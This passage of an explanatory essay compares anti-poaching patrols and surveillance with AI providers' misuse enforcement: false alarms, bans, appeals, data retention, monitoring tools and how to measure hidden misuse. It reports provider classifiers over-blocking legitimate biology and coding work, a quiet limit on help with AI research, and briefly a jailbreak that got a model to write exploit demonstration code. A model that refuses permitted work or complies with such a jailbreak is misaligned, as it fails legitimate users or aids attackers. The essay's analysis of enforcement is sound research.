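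The share of banned accounts that appealed has stayed between 3% and 4% since late 2024. Appeals succeeded 4% of the time in late 2024, according to figures in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and 11% of the time in early 2026. Bans may have become less accurate as their number grew, or Anthropic may have become more willing to reverse them.

Automated enforcement can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) reports that one fault may have led Discord, a chat service, to wrongly ban around 8,200 accounts. When an AI system at Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, bans users by mistake, they can often appeal only to more AI, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

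Users can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. Anthropic at first made Fable 5 less effective at helping with requests aimed at developing frontier AI models, without telling users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology and its promise to make the limit visible.

### Keeping everyone's conversations

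A provider can weigh evidence from a whole account only if it stores what its users write, and nearly all of those users are innocent. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers. The records were meant to help it detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives, so users would lose some privacy but face fewer false alarms. Anthropic promised to log every time staff looked at the data.

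By September it had retreated somewhat. Under a new scheme for large customers, the customer stores the data and by default does any human review. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no data storage. This improves their privacy but leaves less of a record in which to find a slow attack.

Anthropic's Clio is designed to learn from conversations without exposing the people in them. It uses AI models to remove personal details and reports only on groups of conversations (*Clio*, 2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of ways to extract private information from Clio's output, describes the steps. A model records the main points of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, without identifying details. Clio then groups similar conversations, discards small groups (fewer than 50 chats, for example), and summarises the rest. Another model scores each summary from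 1 to 5 for privacy.

Clio's minimum group size protects individuals, so it also hides a lone misuser. Clio is better suited to finding a campaign spread across hundreds of similar conversations. It could also show a provider which harmless subjects its classifiers keep flagging.

### What enforcement costs people near parks

Surveillance in parks also mostly affects people who aren't poaching. The Conversation's *Camera traps designed for animals are now invading human privacy* describes a survey of 235 researchers who had set up camera traps. More than 90% had photographed people, but fewer than 9% of that group had intended to. Yet almost half of the researchers with pictures of apparently illegal activity used them for park management or law enforcement, sometimes by passing them to the police.

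Trishant Simlai, a researcher at Cambridge, spent 14 months interviewing 270 people who live around Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India. The University of Cambridge reports that he found local officials and male villagers using cameras and drones to watch women without their consent. The women go into the forest lawfully to collect firewood and grass. Mongabay India's *Privacy concerns rise as wildlife surveillance tech watches people* (2023) notes that the cameras are also in the reserve's buffer zones, where the rules allow some human activity.

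Rangers flew drones over the women to frighten them out of the forest, according to the University of Cambridge. Women who felt watched by the cameras talked and sang more quietly, which makes them more likely to surprise an elephant or a tiger. A tiger has since killed one of the women Simlai interviewed, though that doesn't show the cameras caused her death. The university calls Corbett a worst case, so it is a poor guide to how often such abuse happens elsewhere.

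Objecting to surveillance can look like guilt. When somebody damages a camera trap, wildlife researchers often assume the person wanted to destroy evidence of a crime. In Sanctuary Nature Foundation's *Negotiating The Gaze*, Simlai instead traces the damage to the area's social and political history. An AI provider could make a similar mistake by treating VPN use as a sign of misuse. The operators of the Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned used VPNs to hide their location, but so do many people who only want privacy.

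Most wrongly flagged AI users suffer nothing comparable. A biologist whose question goes to a weaker model loses some time and may get a worse answer. A ban does more harm, especially to people who need the account for work, but Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that individual subscribers banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data. A user can also try another provider, while a woman who needs firewood can't easily find another forest. The nearest equivalent to what happened at Corbett would be a mistaken referral to the police. No provider appears to publish how many of its referrals involved people who turned out to be harmless.

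The two burdens are more alike in who bears them. Both fall mostly on people with lawful reasons to be where the offenders are, such as women gathering firewood or people who work in biology and network security.

### Whether these costs reduce cooperation

Critics of militarised conservation argue that it defeats its own purpose because it does nothing about the reasons people hunt and may give people whom conservation has already pushed aside a moral justification for hunting illegally. When monitoring and arrests increased in Mozambique's Limpopo National Park, residents reacted with fear and anger.

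Frightened, angry people plausibly help rangers less, but this is hard to show. A convincing study would compare tips, or snares, in villages before and after a park began flying drones, and do the same in similar villages without drones. Simlai's interviews establish how surveillance felt to the people under it, not whether it changed how much they helped rangers. A simple comparison between parks wouldn't settle the question either, because parks with more poaching may both police more harshly and already have worse relations with their neighbours. The harm to the women at Corbett is reason enough to stop flying drones at them, whether or not the flights also reduce the number of tips rangers receive.

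The evidence for AI is even thinner. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Perla's business gains when customers spread their work across models, and wanting to use Claude less doesn't show that users would refuse to report misuse. Still, there is some cause for concern, because security researchers are the people most likely to notice a new jailbreak in the cyber safeguards, and those safeguards interrupt them more than almost anyone else. Anthropic now runs a programme through which researchers can submit jailbreaks, so it could check whether those it has blocked most often submit fewer reports.

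### When missing one case could be catastrophic

Anthropic defends its false alarms by arguing that some misses would be far worse. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same policy in cybersecurity as a "safety margin", meaning that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless.

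At the earlier rate of 53 false alarms for each true one, and $20 of wasted time per false alarm, stopping one misuser costs about $1,050. Blocking is worthwhile if it prevents more than that much harm on average. A biological attack could do billions of dollars of harm, so even a very small chance of preventing one would justify interrupting a great many biologists.

The benefit of a block is the harm it prevents, which is smaller if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests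 during routine coding. By Anthropic's own account, then, users got more false alarms so that attackers couldn't use Fable 5 for something they could easily have got from another model.

After learning of the Amazon report, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and most users had no access for nearly three weeks.

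Blocking also carries catastrophic risks if it delays a treatment or leaves a hospital's software unpatched. An argument for blocking a reply doesn't justify harsher measures. If a wrongful ban costs its victim $500 instead of $20, stopping one misuser at the same precision costs about $26,000. A false report to the police could cost an innocent person far more. A precision of 2% may be tolerable in a classifier that hands a question to a weaker model, but it would be indefensible in one that banned or reported people without a human check.

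Anthropic has kept its cyber and biology safeguards in Fable 5.2, which it released in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with legitimate work in either field can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. This should spare the organisations it accepts many false alarms, but a student or independent researcher who can't show the right credentials will still get them.

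## What enforcement records show about hidden offending

Suppose patrols in a park walk 100 km one month and find 20 snares, then walk 200 km the next month and find 30. The total rose by half, but managers usually divide it by the distance walked to get catch per unit effort, a measure borrowed from fisheries. This rate fell from 20 snares per 100 km to 15, so poaching seems to be down by a quarter.

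But there may have been 40 snares in both months. For simplicity, assume that rangers log each snare and leave it in place. Suppose also that in every 100 km they walk, they find half the snares they haven't yet found that month. In the first month they walk 100 km and find 20 snares. In the second they walk 200 km, finding 20 over the first 100 km and 10 over the next. Catch per unit effort drops by a quarter, although nobody has added or removed a snare.

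The same two entries also fit a real decline. If patrols find 20% of the snares for every 100 km they walk, there were 100 snares in the first month and 75 in the second. They even fit an increase. If new recruits who find only 5% per 100 km did half of the second month's walking, the number of snares rose from 100 to 120.

Keane (2010), in *Understanding rule-breaking behaviour in conservation*, sets out the assumption behind the measure:

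C = qNE

where C is the number of offences found, N the number committed, E the effort, and q the detectability, or the share of offences that one unit of effort finds. Dividing by E leaves qN. Catch per unit effort therefore follows N only while q stays the same, and q changes with the rangers' skill and morale, the weather, where they search and how well poachers hide. Keane quotes two fisheries scientists, Hilborn and Walters, who concluded that catch rates had failed to track fish numbers in almost every case that anyone could test.

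The catch rate can understate or overstate a decline in poaching. If rangers get better at finding snares while poachers set fewer, the rate stays level and managers may overspend on a shrinking problem. If poachers learn to predict patrols, the rate falls faster than poaching does, and managers may relax too early.

### A simulated park

Researchers can't easily check the measure in a real park, because nobody knows how much poaching actually happens there. In *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2019) simulated a park and set the amount of poaching themselves.

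The simulation runs for 80 steps and treats the park as a single place, with no map. In each step t, H potential poachers commit α offences each. Evidence from earlier steps may still be lying around, so the number of offences that patrols could find is

Aₜ = αₜH + p(Aₜ₋₁ − Dₜ₋₁)

where D is the number that patrols found and p is the share of undiscovered evidence that lasts into the next step. In the basic version p is zero, so anything rangers miss disappears at the end of the step. Patrols find

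Dₜ = [1 − (1 − z)ᴱ]Aₜ

where E is the patrol effort in that step and z, set at 10%, is the chance of noticing an offence when a patrol passes close to it. This is the formula for repeated searches again, with effort in place of the number of searches.

In half the runs, patrols deter poachers, so more patrol effort in one step leads to fewer offences in the next, with a 20% cut at the highest effort. In most runs, offending also rises or falls by as much as half, or varies with the seasons, for reasons unrelated to patrols. Patrol effort holds steady, rises or falls, depending on the run.

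The usual check for deterrence is to plot catch per unit effort against patrol effort and look for a downward slope. This check was unreliable when patrol effort and poaching were both changing over time. If effort shrank while poaching grew for unrelated reasons, the slope was negative even though patrols deterred nobody. If both shrank, the plot missed real deterrence. Slopes averaged −0.06 with deterrence and −0.01 without, but they varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.17) that a manager would learn almost nothing from a single plot of one park.

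Dobson and colleagues recommend comparing changes instead, by checking whether the catch rate drops just after patrol effort rises. Suppose a falling price for wild meat reduces the snares found per 100 km by one every month, while the park adds 20 km of patrolling, then 10, then 30, then 10. A plot of catch rate against effort would slope downward, which looks like deterrence. But the catch rate falls by one after every increase, whether 10 km or 30 km. If patrols were responsible, the biggest drop should have followed the biggest increase.

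With this method, slopes averaged −0.05 when patrols deterred poachers and zero when they didn't, with very little variation between runs. The method depends on knowing roughly how long poachers take to react and on evidence that disappears quickly. Changes in patrol effort explained 89% of the variation in the catch rate when evidence vanished after each step, but only 2% when nine-tenths of it survived, as snares might. The method works best when patrols find no more than about 6% of what is there in each step, since the slope flattens as they find more.

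The simulation is also an easy test, because its poachers react exactly one step later and in proportion to patrol effort, which is the pattern the method is designed to detect.

### Four real parks

Dancer and colleagues tried the method on their 7,082 patrols. They measured effort as the percentage of one-kilometre squares that patrols entered, and counted the squares where rangers found snares or met people. Since nobody knew how fast poachers react, they grouped the records into periods of 14, 28 and 42 days. With four parks, two kinds of evidence and three period lengths, they ran 24 tests.

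Three of the 24 tests showed a statistically significant drop after patrolling increased. Snaring fell in a grassland park over 28 days. Rangers met fewer people in a forest park over 42 days, and in another grassland park over 14 days. If patrols had no effect anywhere, chance would produce a drop that clear in about one test in 40, or 0.6 of the 24, so three is more than expected. But no park showed the effect for both snares and people, and no effect appeared at more than one period length. Two of the three drops disappeared when the researchers counted individual snares or people instead of squares.

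The sizes of the effects are also hard to believe. In one park, a 1% increase in effort predicted a fall of 0.039 in a catch rate that averaged 0.034, and a rate can't fall below zero. In the three positive cases, changes in patrolling explained between 14% and 30% of the variation in the catch rate, so most of the variation came from something else.

Dancer and colleagues describe the support they found for deterrence as weak, which seems right. Even a real drop in poaching wouldn't show that poachers had given up, because they could have moved outside the park or waited. A flat plot wouldn't rule out deterrence either, because if a little patrolling deters as well as a lot, changes in effort won't affect poaching. Snares are an especially poor test, since three of the parks didn't record whether a snare was old or new, and an old one may have gone unnoticed through several changes in patrolling.

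### Separating presence from detection

Ecologists have another approach, the occupancy model, which estimates detectability from the records. It needs several visits to each square on a map. Let ψ be the chance that poachers use a square, and d the chance that one visit finds evidence if they do. The chance of finding evidence only on the second of two visits is ψ(1 − d)d. The chance of finding nothing on either is

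ψ(1 − d)² + (1 − ψ)

The first term covers squares where both visits missed the poaching, and the second covers squares with no poaching. Squares where only one visit found poaching show how often searchers miss it. A computer then finds the values of ψ and d that best fit all the results.

The correction for missed signs can be large. In a survey of red pandas in Nepal, *Landscape variables affecting the Himalayan red panda Ailurus fulgens occupancy*, searchers found signs in 32% of squares, and the model raised that to 48%. Adding predictions for unsurveyed squares lowered the estimate to 40%. For tigers in India, by contrast, *Prioritizing Tiger Conservation through Landscape Genetics and Habitat Linkages* reports a difference of only 3.4% between raw and corrected figures, because the surveys were long and repeated many times.

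Simple occupancy models assume that a square's status doesn't change between visits. Poachers come and go, so *Trophic Scaling and Occupancy Analysis Reveals a Lion Population* instead estimated the chance that bushmeat poachers use a site at all. It used photographs from 82 camera stations in Mozambique's Limpopo National Park. Ranger patrols add another problem, because removing a snare on one visit changes what rangers can find on the next.

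For a square that rangers have never visited, the model has only features such as the distance to water or to the nearest village. Its estimate relies on the assumption that poaching depends on those features in the same way as it does where rangers patrol. That assumption is least safe when poachers choose a place because rangers never go there. Keane's map of Masoala National Park in Madagascar shows that patrols between 2005 and 2007 were concentrated around the park's edge and that large areas had none. He concludes that records like these contain essentially no information about offending in the unpatrolled areas.

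*Rangers and modellers collaborate to build and evaluate spatial models* (Kuiper, Kavhu and colleagues, 2020) examines elephant poaching in Zimbabwe's Zambezi Valley, where rangers found 201 poached elephants between 2000 and 2017. Correcting the raw records for where rangers had patrolled changed the map of poaching, and different correction methods produced different maps.

The researchers took the results back to the rangers. According to The Conversation's *Statistical models and ranger insights help identify patterns in elephant poaching*, some of the predictions made no sense to the rangers, and the discussion exposed poor assumptions behind one of the corrections. This was a sensible check, but the rangers presumably know least about the places they seldom visit.

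In *Maximising ranger-collected data on elephant poaching*, Kuiper simulated patrols at the same site to test how much poaching would have to change before patrol records showed it. A 25% fall over one to three years was almost impossible to detect, even with heavy patrolling, while a 75% fall was often detectable even with light patrolling. Increases were harder to detect than decreases of the same size.

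### What a rise in bans can mean

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, but outsiders don't know how many classifiers it ran in either period, how sensitive they were, or how many hours reviewers worked. Dobson and colleagues' method needs these measures of effort. Even with them, four half-yearly totals would give only three changes to plot, and a provider that catches most misuse would be well outside the range where the method works best.

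The number of bans depends on how many people misuse the system, how many accounts each of them opens, what share of those accounts the provider detects, and how readily it bans them. If the number of users, the number of accounts per offender, and the share of their accounts detected all doubled, bans would rise eightfold even though the share of users who were offenders had not changed.

The number of accounts per offender can vary enormously. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial services that resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. When Anthropic bans one of their accounts, another replaces it, and a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts. That number equals nearly 3% of the number of accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2025.

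The stated grounds for a ban have also changed. Anthropic listed only breaches of its usage policy when it published its figures for early 2025, then added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries when it published those for late 2025. The wider definition could explain some of the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million. It can't explain the much bigger rise in the next period, because the stated grounds were the same as in late 2025.

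The ban totals show how much enforcement there was and, after subtracting mistakes, give a minimum for the number of accounts that broke the rules. They don't show whether misuse became more common. A provider could estimate that better by running the same old classifier on comparable samples of traffic from both periods, though offenders might have learned to avoid it in the meantime. The fall from 1.1 million bans in late 2024 to 690,000 in early 2025 is just as ambiguous, since either fewer offenders or better-hidden ones could explain it.

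Case reports contain much more detail than ban totals, but they have the same weakness. Anthropic says AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report, and concludes that such operations are becoming more autonomous. That may well be true, but investigators chose the cases for being notable and novel, and an attack run by AI agents is more notable than a criminal asking for help with an email.

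A lack of cases is also hard to interpret. Only one case of misuse in that report involved Claude Fable or Mythos models, and it was illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). The models' stronger safeguards may be the reason there were so few. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 came out only in June and was then unavailable for nearly three weeks. Attackers may have had too little time with it, or Anthropic may have missed the ones who succeeded.

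Google's threat analysts faced a similar difficulty in January 2025, when they reported that Iranian groups used Gemini more than any other state-backed hackers they had identified. Iranian groups might have used Gemini the most, or Google might have been better at recognising them than other groups.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse to a standard database of attackers' techniques. The result resembles the uncorrected map of elephant carcasses because it shows only what the attackers Anthropic caught were doing. It would omit any technique that neither Anthropic's software nor its investigators can recognise.

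A single provider also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that offenders may use different AI models for different stages of their work. If a group moves one stage from ChatGPT to an open-weight model, OpenAI may find less misuse even though the group does just as much harm.

### Reading a random sample

Fisheries scientists check catch rates against surveys that don't depend on fishing boats, and conservation researchers can do the same with patrol records. For *Habitat use of and threats to African large carnivores*, a survey team covered 2,235 km of its own routes across eight protected areas and recorded illegal activity. Independent surveys can also be biased. Keane gives the example of the orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that swims away from cameras as well as nets.

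The AI equivalent is to draw conversations at random from all traffic, whether or not a classifier flagged them, and have trained reviewers read them. The share that turn out to be misuse estimates the base rate. The share of those misuse conversations that the classifiers had flagged estimates how much misuse the classifiers catch. Users can't avoid this survey because they can't tell which conversations the provider has drawn.

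Social media companies already publish estimates of how common rule-breaking content is, which they call prevalence. Facebook samples views of content to estimate what share of them are of content that breaks a given rule. In the third quarter of 2020, it removed 22.1 million pieces of hate speech and estimated that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views. By the second quarter of 2021, removals had risen to 31.5 million, but prevalence had fallen to about 5 in 10,000. Someone who saw only the removals would have thought the problem was growing. Facebook wrote the rules and ran the review itself, so these figures depend on its own judgement of what counts as hate speech.

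Serious AI misuse is probably far rarer than hate speech was on Facebook, so the sample must be correspondingly larger. The table is based on an assumed review time of one minute per conversation.

| Share of conversations that are misuse | Sample needed to expect 10 cases | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 167 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,667 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 166,667 hours |

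The review in the last row would take about 83 people a year, and almost all the conversations they read would be innocent. Ten cases would still give only a rough estimate, because chance could plausibly put the true rate between half and nearly twice that figure. To distinguish a 25% fall from chance, the provider would need more than 100 cases in each period, which would mean reviewing over 100 million conversations each time.

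A sample that contains no misuse still puts an upper limit on the rate. If the sample has n conversations, the provider can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. A clean sample of 10,000 therefore rules out rates above about 3 in 10,000, but it is too small to reveal much about misuse that occurs once in a million conversations. Facebook had the same problem with terrorist content. Its reviewers often found too few examples to estimate prevalence, so the company could give only an upper limit.

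A provider can save effort by sampling suspicious traffic more heavily and adjusting for it afterwards. Suppose 1,000 of a billion conversations are misuse, and 800 of those are among the million that a classifier scores as most suspicious. Reading 20,000 from that million should turn up about 16 cases, enough for a fair estimate of the 800. The other 200 are spread over 999 million conversations, and the provider would have to read about 50 million of them to expect ten cases. Sampling this way greatly reduces the reading needed to measure misuse that the classifier partly detects, but finding misuse that it misses entirely still takes nearly as much reading as before.

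Having a slower, more capable AI model read the conversations first is more promising. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, a sample of 10 million would leave about 10,000 false alarms, which one person could check in a year at ten minutes each. The estimate would still leave out any misuse the model missed, but planting realistic test cases in the sample could measure part of that gap. If the model caught 80% of the planted cases, ten real finds would suggest that the sample contained 12 or 13. Sampling whole accounts instead of single conversations would include misuse spread over several requests.

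## Whether the risk of being caught deters

The broadest review of whether patrols work, *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation* (Rytwinski, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), started with 57 studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Only 15 both measured wildlife abundance and had a time or place without patrols for comparison. Wildlife tended to be more abundant where rangers patrolled, but the parks had also taken other measures, and the researchers couldn't establish that the patrols were responsible.

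Wildlife can also recover because rangers remove snares, even if hunters keep setting new ones. Only five of the 15 studies also reported a fall in poaching, and only three of those five had anything to compare it with. Conservation Evidence's *Provide/increase anti-poaching patrols* lists three before-and-after studies. One found more mammals after patrols began, and the other two found no increase in tigers.

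*Private management of African protected areas improves wildlife and tourism outcomes* estimates that elephant poaching fell by 35%, relative to the average in comparison areas, when the organisation African Parks took over a park's management. But a new manager changes much more than the patrols, so this estimate does not isolate the effect of patrolling.

Rangers rarely catch poachers. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) reports that patrols in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park recorded 2,063 observations of poaching between 2010 and 2016. Rangers saw poachers in 111 of these cases and made an arrest or imposed a fine in 54, about one for every 38 observations. If patrols greatly reduce poaching, they probably do so mostly by deterring people, who may fear punishment or expect to lose their snares before catching anything.

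### Repeated visits in Rwanda and Uganda

*Are ranger patrols effective in reducing poaching-related threats within protected areas?* (Moore, Mulindahabi and colleagues, 2018) used ten years of ranger records from Nyungwe National Park in Rwanda to fit an occupancy model, which estimates how likely poaching is to appear at a site or disappear from it from one year to the next. The model gives a 7% chance that poaching at a site will be gone a year later with no ranger visits, 20% with 20 visits a year and 57% with 50.

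These three numbers come from a fitted curve. They are consistent with each extra visit raising the odds of disappearance by about 6%, so the 57% depends on that pattern continuing up to about one visit a week.

Xu and colleagues object that the analysis doesn't control for how hard rangers were searching at the time. If rangers visit a site 50 times in the first year and ten times in the second, they will probably find fewer snares in the second year even if poachers set just as many. The first year's heavy patrolling will then seem to have driven the poachers away. Moore and colleagues' model allows for missed signs of poaching, which answers part of the objection, but to answer all of it, the model would have to let the chance of missing them change with each year's patrolling.

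Xu and colleagues therefore put current and past patrolling into the same model. They divided Queen Elizabeth and another Ugandan park, Murchison Falls, into one-kilometre squares. The chance that rangers detect poaching in square i depends on

aᵢ + β × current effort + γ × past effort

where aᵢ is how attractive the square is to poachers, β measures how much more rangers find when they search harder, and γ measures deterrence. A logistic function turns the total into a probability. They ran eight versions, comparing months, quarters or years, and γ was negative in all of them. One standard deviation more of past patrolling went with a drop of between 4% and 26% in the odds of finding poaching.

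They then replaced past patrolling with past finds, on the theory that a poacher seldom sees a ranger but notices when his snares are gone. The effect was larger in six of the eight versions. If the theory is right, a park could deter more poaching with the same number of rangers by sending them where they will find more snares.

The results call for some caution because Xu and colleagues give no margins of error and several estimates are almost identical in the two parks. The year-on-year value of γ, for example, is −0.306 in both. Agreement to three decimal places is more likely to come from the data processing or the fitting method than from poachers in both parks responding to patrols in the same way.

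The result for past finds may also be partly a statistical artifact. If rangers find snares in a square in one year out of six, purely by chance, the model treats that rate as normal for the square. The empty year after the find then looks better than normal, as if removing the snares had worked. This bias is worst when there are few periods to compare. The largest effects in the study come from the yearly comparisons, and seven years of data allow only six of those.

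### A natural experiment at Murchison Falls

Rangers usually patrol where they expect poachers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of patrols from the reasons for them. To measure that effect, researchers need patrols to change for some unrelated reason. A trial of poaching-prediction software at Murchison Falls provided such a change by encouraging rangers to visit places they might otherwise have skipped. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes what appears to be the same trial, in which rangers found poaching in 38 squares. *On the Effect of Ranger Patrols on Deterring Poaching* (Guo, 2022) describes the sites as randomly selected.

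In *Patrols Deter Poachers*, Guo, Xu and Perrault (2022) matched squares that had similar patrol histories and similar predicted poaching but different amounts of patrolling during the trial. They used a neural network to estimate how likely a patrol of a given length was to detect poaching, and used those estimates to account for snares that rangers had missed. They then checked whether squares with extra patrols had less poaching afterwards.

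According to the latest estimate, in a talk abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events listing, one more kilometre of patrol in a square kilometre cuts the probability of poaching there in the next month by 45.0%. A 20% chance of poaching would fall to 11%. The effect was greatest in accessible areas. The researchers also estimate that allocating patrols better could increase deterrence by up to 46.6%, which might save the park about $300,000 a year.

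This study has the best design of any in this section, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 2022 version of the analysis found that an extra unit of patrolling cut the odds of poaching by about 27% (95% interval 5% to 44%). The newer figure lies just outside that range, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on the data and modelling choices. The full paper was still under review in September 2025 (Columbia Engineering, 2025).

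The outcome is also partly estimated by the model, since nobody observed the snares that rangers missed. And a month is short enough that some of the drop could be the delay before poachers replace the snares that rangers took.

A 45% drop in one square also means a much smaller drop across the whole park. If rangers walked an extra kilometre in a fifth of the squares, and those squares had average levels of poaching, total poaching would fall by about 9%, or less if some poachers moved to other squares.

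### Eleven years of snare removal in Viet Nam

Between 2011 and 2021, rangers removed 118,151 snares and other traps from two adjoining reserves in central Viet Nam. *Addressing the Southeast Asian snaring crisis* (Tilker, Niedballa et al., 2024) estimates that the share of the reserves with snares fell from 50.0% to 31.4%, a relative drop of 37% (95% interval 5% to 59%). The decline was over by 2016, when about 27% of the area had snares.

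Squares that rangers had patrolled more in the previous three years were less likely to have snares in both 2016 and 2021. Fear of arrest is an unlikely explanation, because arrests for snaring are rare there and the law doesn't punish people for carrying wire into a reserve. Tilker and colleagues suggest instead that hunters gave up because snaring had become less profitable.

Their cost figures show how that could happen. Setting a snare costs a hunter about $1.13, including his time, while removing one costs about $20.50. Suppose a snare brings in $3 worth of meat if nobody disturbs it. The hunter makes $1.87. If rangers remove it halfway through its useful life, he makes 37 cents and may decide the walk isn't worth it. Rangers could therefore deter him without identifying him, but at about 18 times his cost per snare.

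An emptier forest would also make snaring less profitable, and hunting had already wiped out many of the larger animals in these reserves. The study can't separate the two explanations, because rangers visited 99.2% of the squares at some point and there was no unpatrolled reserve for comparison. Snares were also more common in remote areas, where patrols were rarer. Hunters may have gone there to avoid rangers or to follow the remaining wildlife.

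### Warning signs without cameras

If the expectation of being caught can deter people by itself, a warning might work even when nobody is watching. Fedurek, Akankwasa and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of warning signs on the presence of snare traps*, tested this in Uganda's Budongo Forest. They fixed 11 signs to trees in one area, each with a picture of a camera and the words "Area monitored" in English and the local language. There were no cameras. A similar area across the road had no signs.

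A team searched both areas 18 times in the year before the signs went up and 18 times in the year after. The number of searches that found snares fell from 14 to seven in the area with signs and from 11 to eight in the other area. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and Fedurek and colleagues concluded that the signs may have discouraged poachers.

But a significant drop in one area and a non-significant drop in the other don't show that the two drops differed significantly. By a rough direct comparison, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The total number of snares fell by 61% in the area with signs and 64% in the area without. One search that found 27 snares inflates the second figure, but without that search the total still fell by 44%. Something other than the signs was probably reducing snaring in both areas, unless the signs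 also deterred poachers across the road.

Fedurek and colleagues interviewed 11 men in a nearby village, all of whom had seen and understood the signs. The researchers expect any effect to fade as people learn that the cameras don't exist.

### Certainty, severity and what offenders know

A park can make poaching riskier by catching more poachers or punishing them more harshly. In Becker's model, an offence is worth (1 − p)R − pF to the offender, where p is the chance of capture, R is the reward and F is the penalty. Raising p makes the offender more likely to be punished and less likely to get the reward, while raising F only makes the punishment worse.

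When the penalty is heavy, doubling the chance of capture reduces an offender's expected gain only slightly more than doubling the penalty does. Suppose a hunter stands to gain $20, but has a 2% chance of being caught, losing the $20 and paying a $500 fine. His expected gain is $9.60. Doubling the fine lowers it to −$0.40, and doubling the chance of capture lowers it to −$0.80. The difference is much larger for an AI misuser who stands to gain $1,000 and would lose only a $20 account. With a 10% chance of being caught before the money comes in, the misuser's expected gain is $898. Doubling the cost of the ban lowers it to $896, while doubling the chance of capture lowers it to $796.

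Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, as Lam, Phung and colleagues (2023) note in *Using a crime prevention framework to evaluate tiger counter-poaching*. The formula hardly explains this for offenders like the hunter. A likely reason is that people give little thought to a punishment they don't expect to receive. In rhino reserves, the risk of being caught and the penalty are together often too low to deter much poaching, according to Kuiper (2025).

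Lam and colleagues studied a project in Kenyir, a 1,200-square-kilometre forest in Malaysia, that concentrated on making poachers more certain to be caught. Rangers and scouts doubled their hours in the forest, borrowed tracking methods from search and rescue teams, and reviewed every failed operation. The odds of detaining a member of a poaching team rose from 1 in 32 in 2015–2016 to 3 in 7 in 2018–2019. Over the same period, the number of incursions by foreign poaching teams fell from 34 to 20.

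The best evidence for deterrence concerns Cambodian teams, who mainly came for agarwood, a valuable fragrant wood. They lived in Malaysia, organised their own trips and spent about $170 each on food and travel, so they could decide a trip wasn't worthwhile and stay at home. But Malaysia routinely deported the Cambodians it arrested. This may explain some of the decline in their poaching, even if the arrests deterred nobody else, because deportation removed experienced poachers and the advice they gave their neighbours.

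Interviews with two Cambodians arrested in 2023 show how deterrence depends on what offenders know. They had heard that the penalty for taking wildlife was very heavy, and their team had come without the usual small snares. They had not heard that rangers in Kenyir now caught many more people, and they didn't know anyone who had been arrested for poaching. They went in for agarwood after talking to neighbours who had come back with a good harvest. Two interviews can't establish a general rule, but the heavy penalty may have changed what these poachers took, while the higher risk of arrest could not deter them because they didn't know about it.

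### Why the remaining offenders are harder to deter

The Vietnamese teams in Kenyir were in a very different position. Agents recruited them in Viet Nam, and two men arrested in 2019 had gone into debt to pay about $500 each in travel costs. Two days after landing, someone drove them to the forest edge for a five-month trip. They hadn't chosen the forest, knew little about its risks and needed to earn the money back. Their manager ran little risk of arrest and lost little if they were caught. Lam and colleagues think general deterrence was unlikely to work on such teams.

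Deterrence works first on people who have little to gain or much to lose. As they drop out, the offenders who remain are on average more committed, even if no individual has changed. This selection effect can make enforcement look more successful than it is.

Suppose 900 casual offenders each commit one offence a month, and 100 determined offenders each commit ten. Each offence by a determined offender also does ten times as much harm as one by a casual offender. Better enforcement deters two-thirds of the casual group and a tenth of the determined group.

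| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 390 | −61% |
| Offences per month | 1,900 | 1,200 | −37% |
| Harm per month | 10,900 | 9,300 | −15% |
| Determined share of offenders | 10% | 23% | more than doubled |

These numbers are invented, but Kenyir is a more extreme real example. Incursions there fell by about 40%, but the number of wire snares found more than quadrupled because Vietnamese teams were setting over eight times as many per trip. A single team set all 330 wire snares recorded for 2019. A manager who counted only incursions would have missed the increase in snares and reported a clear success.

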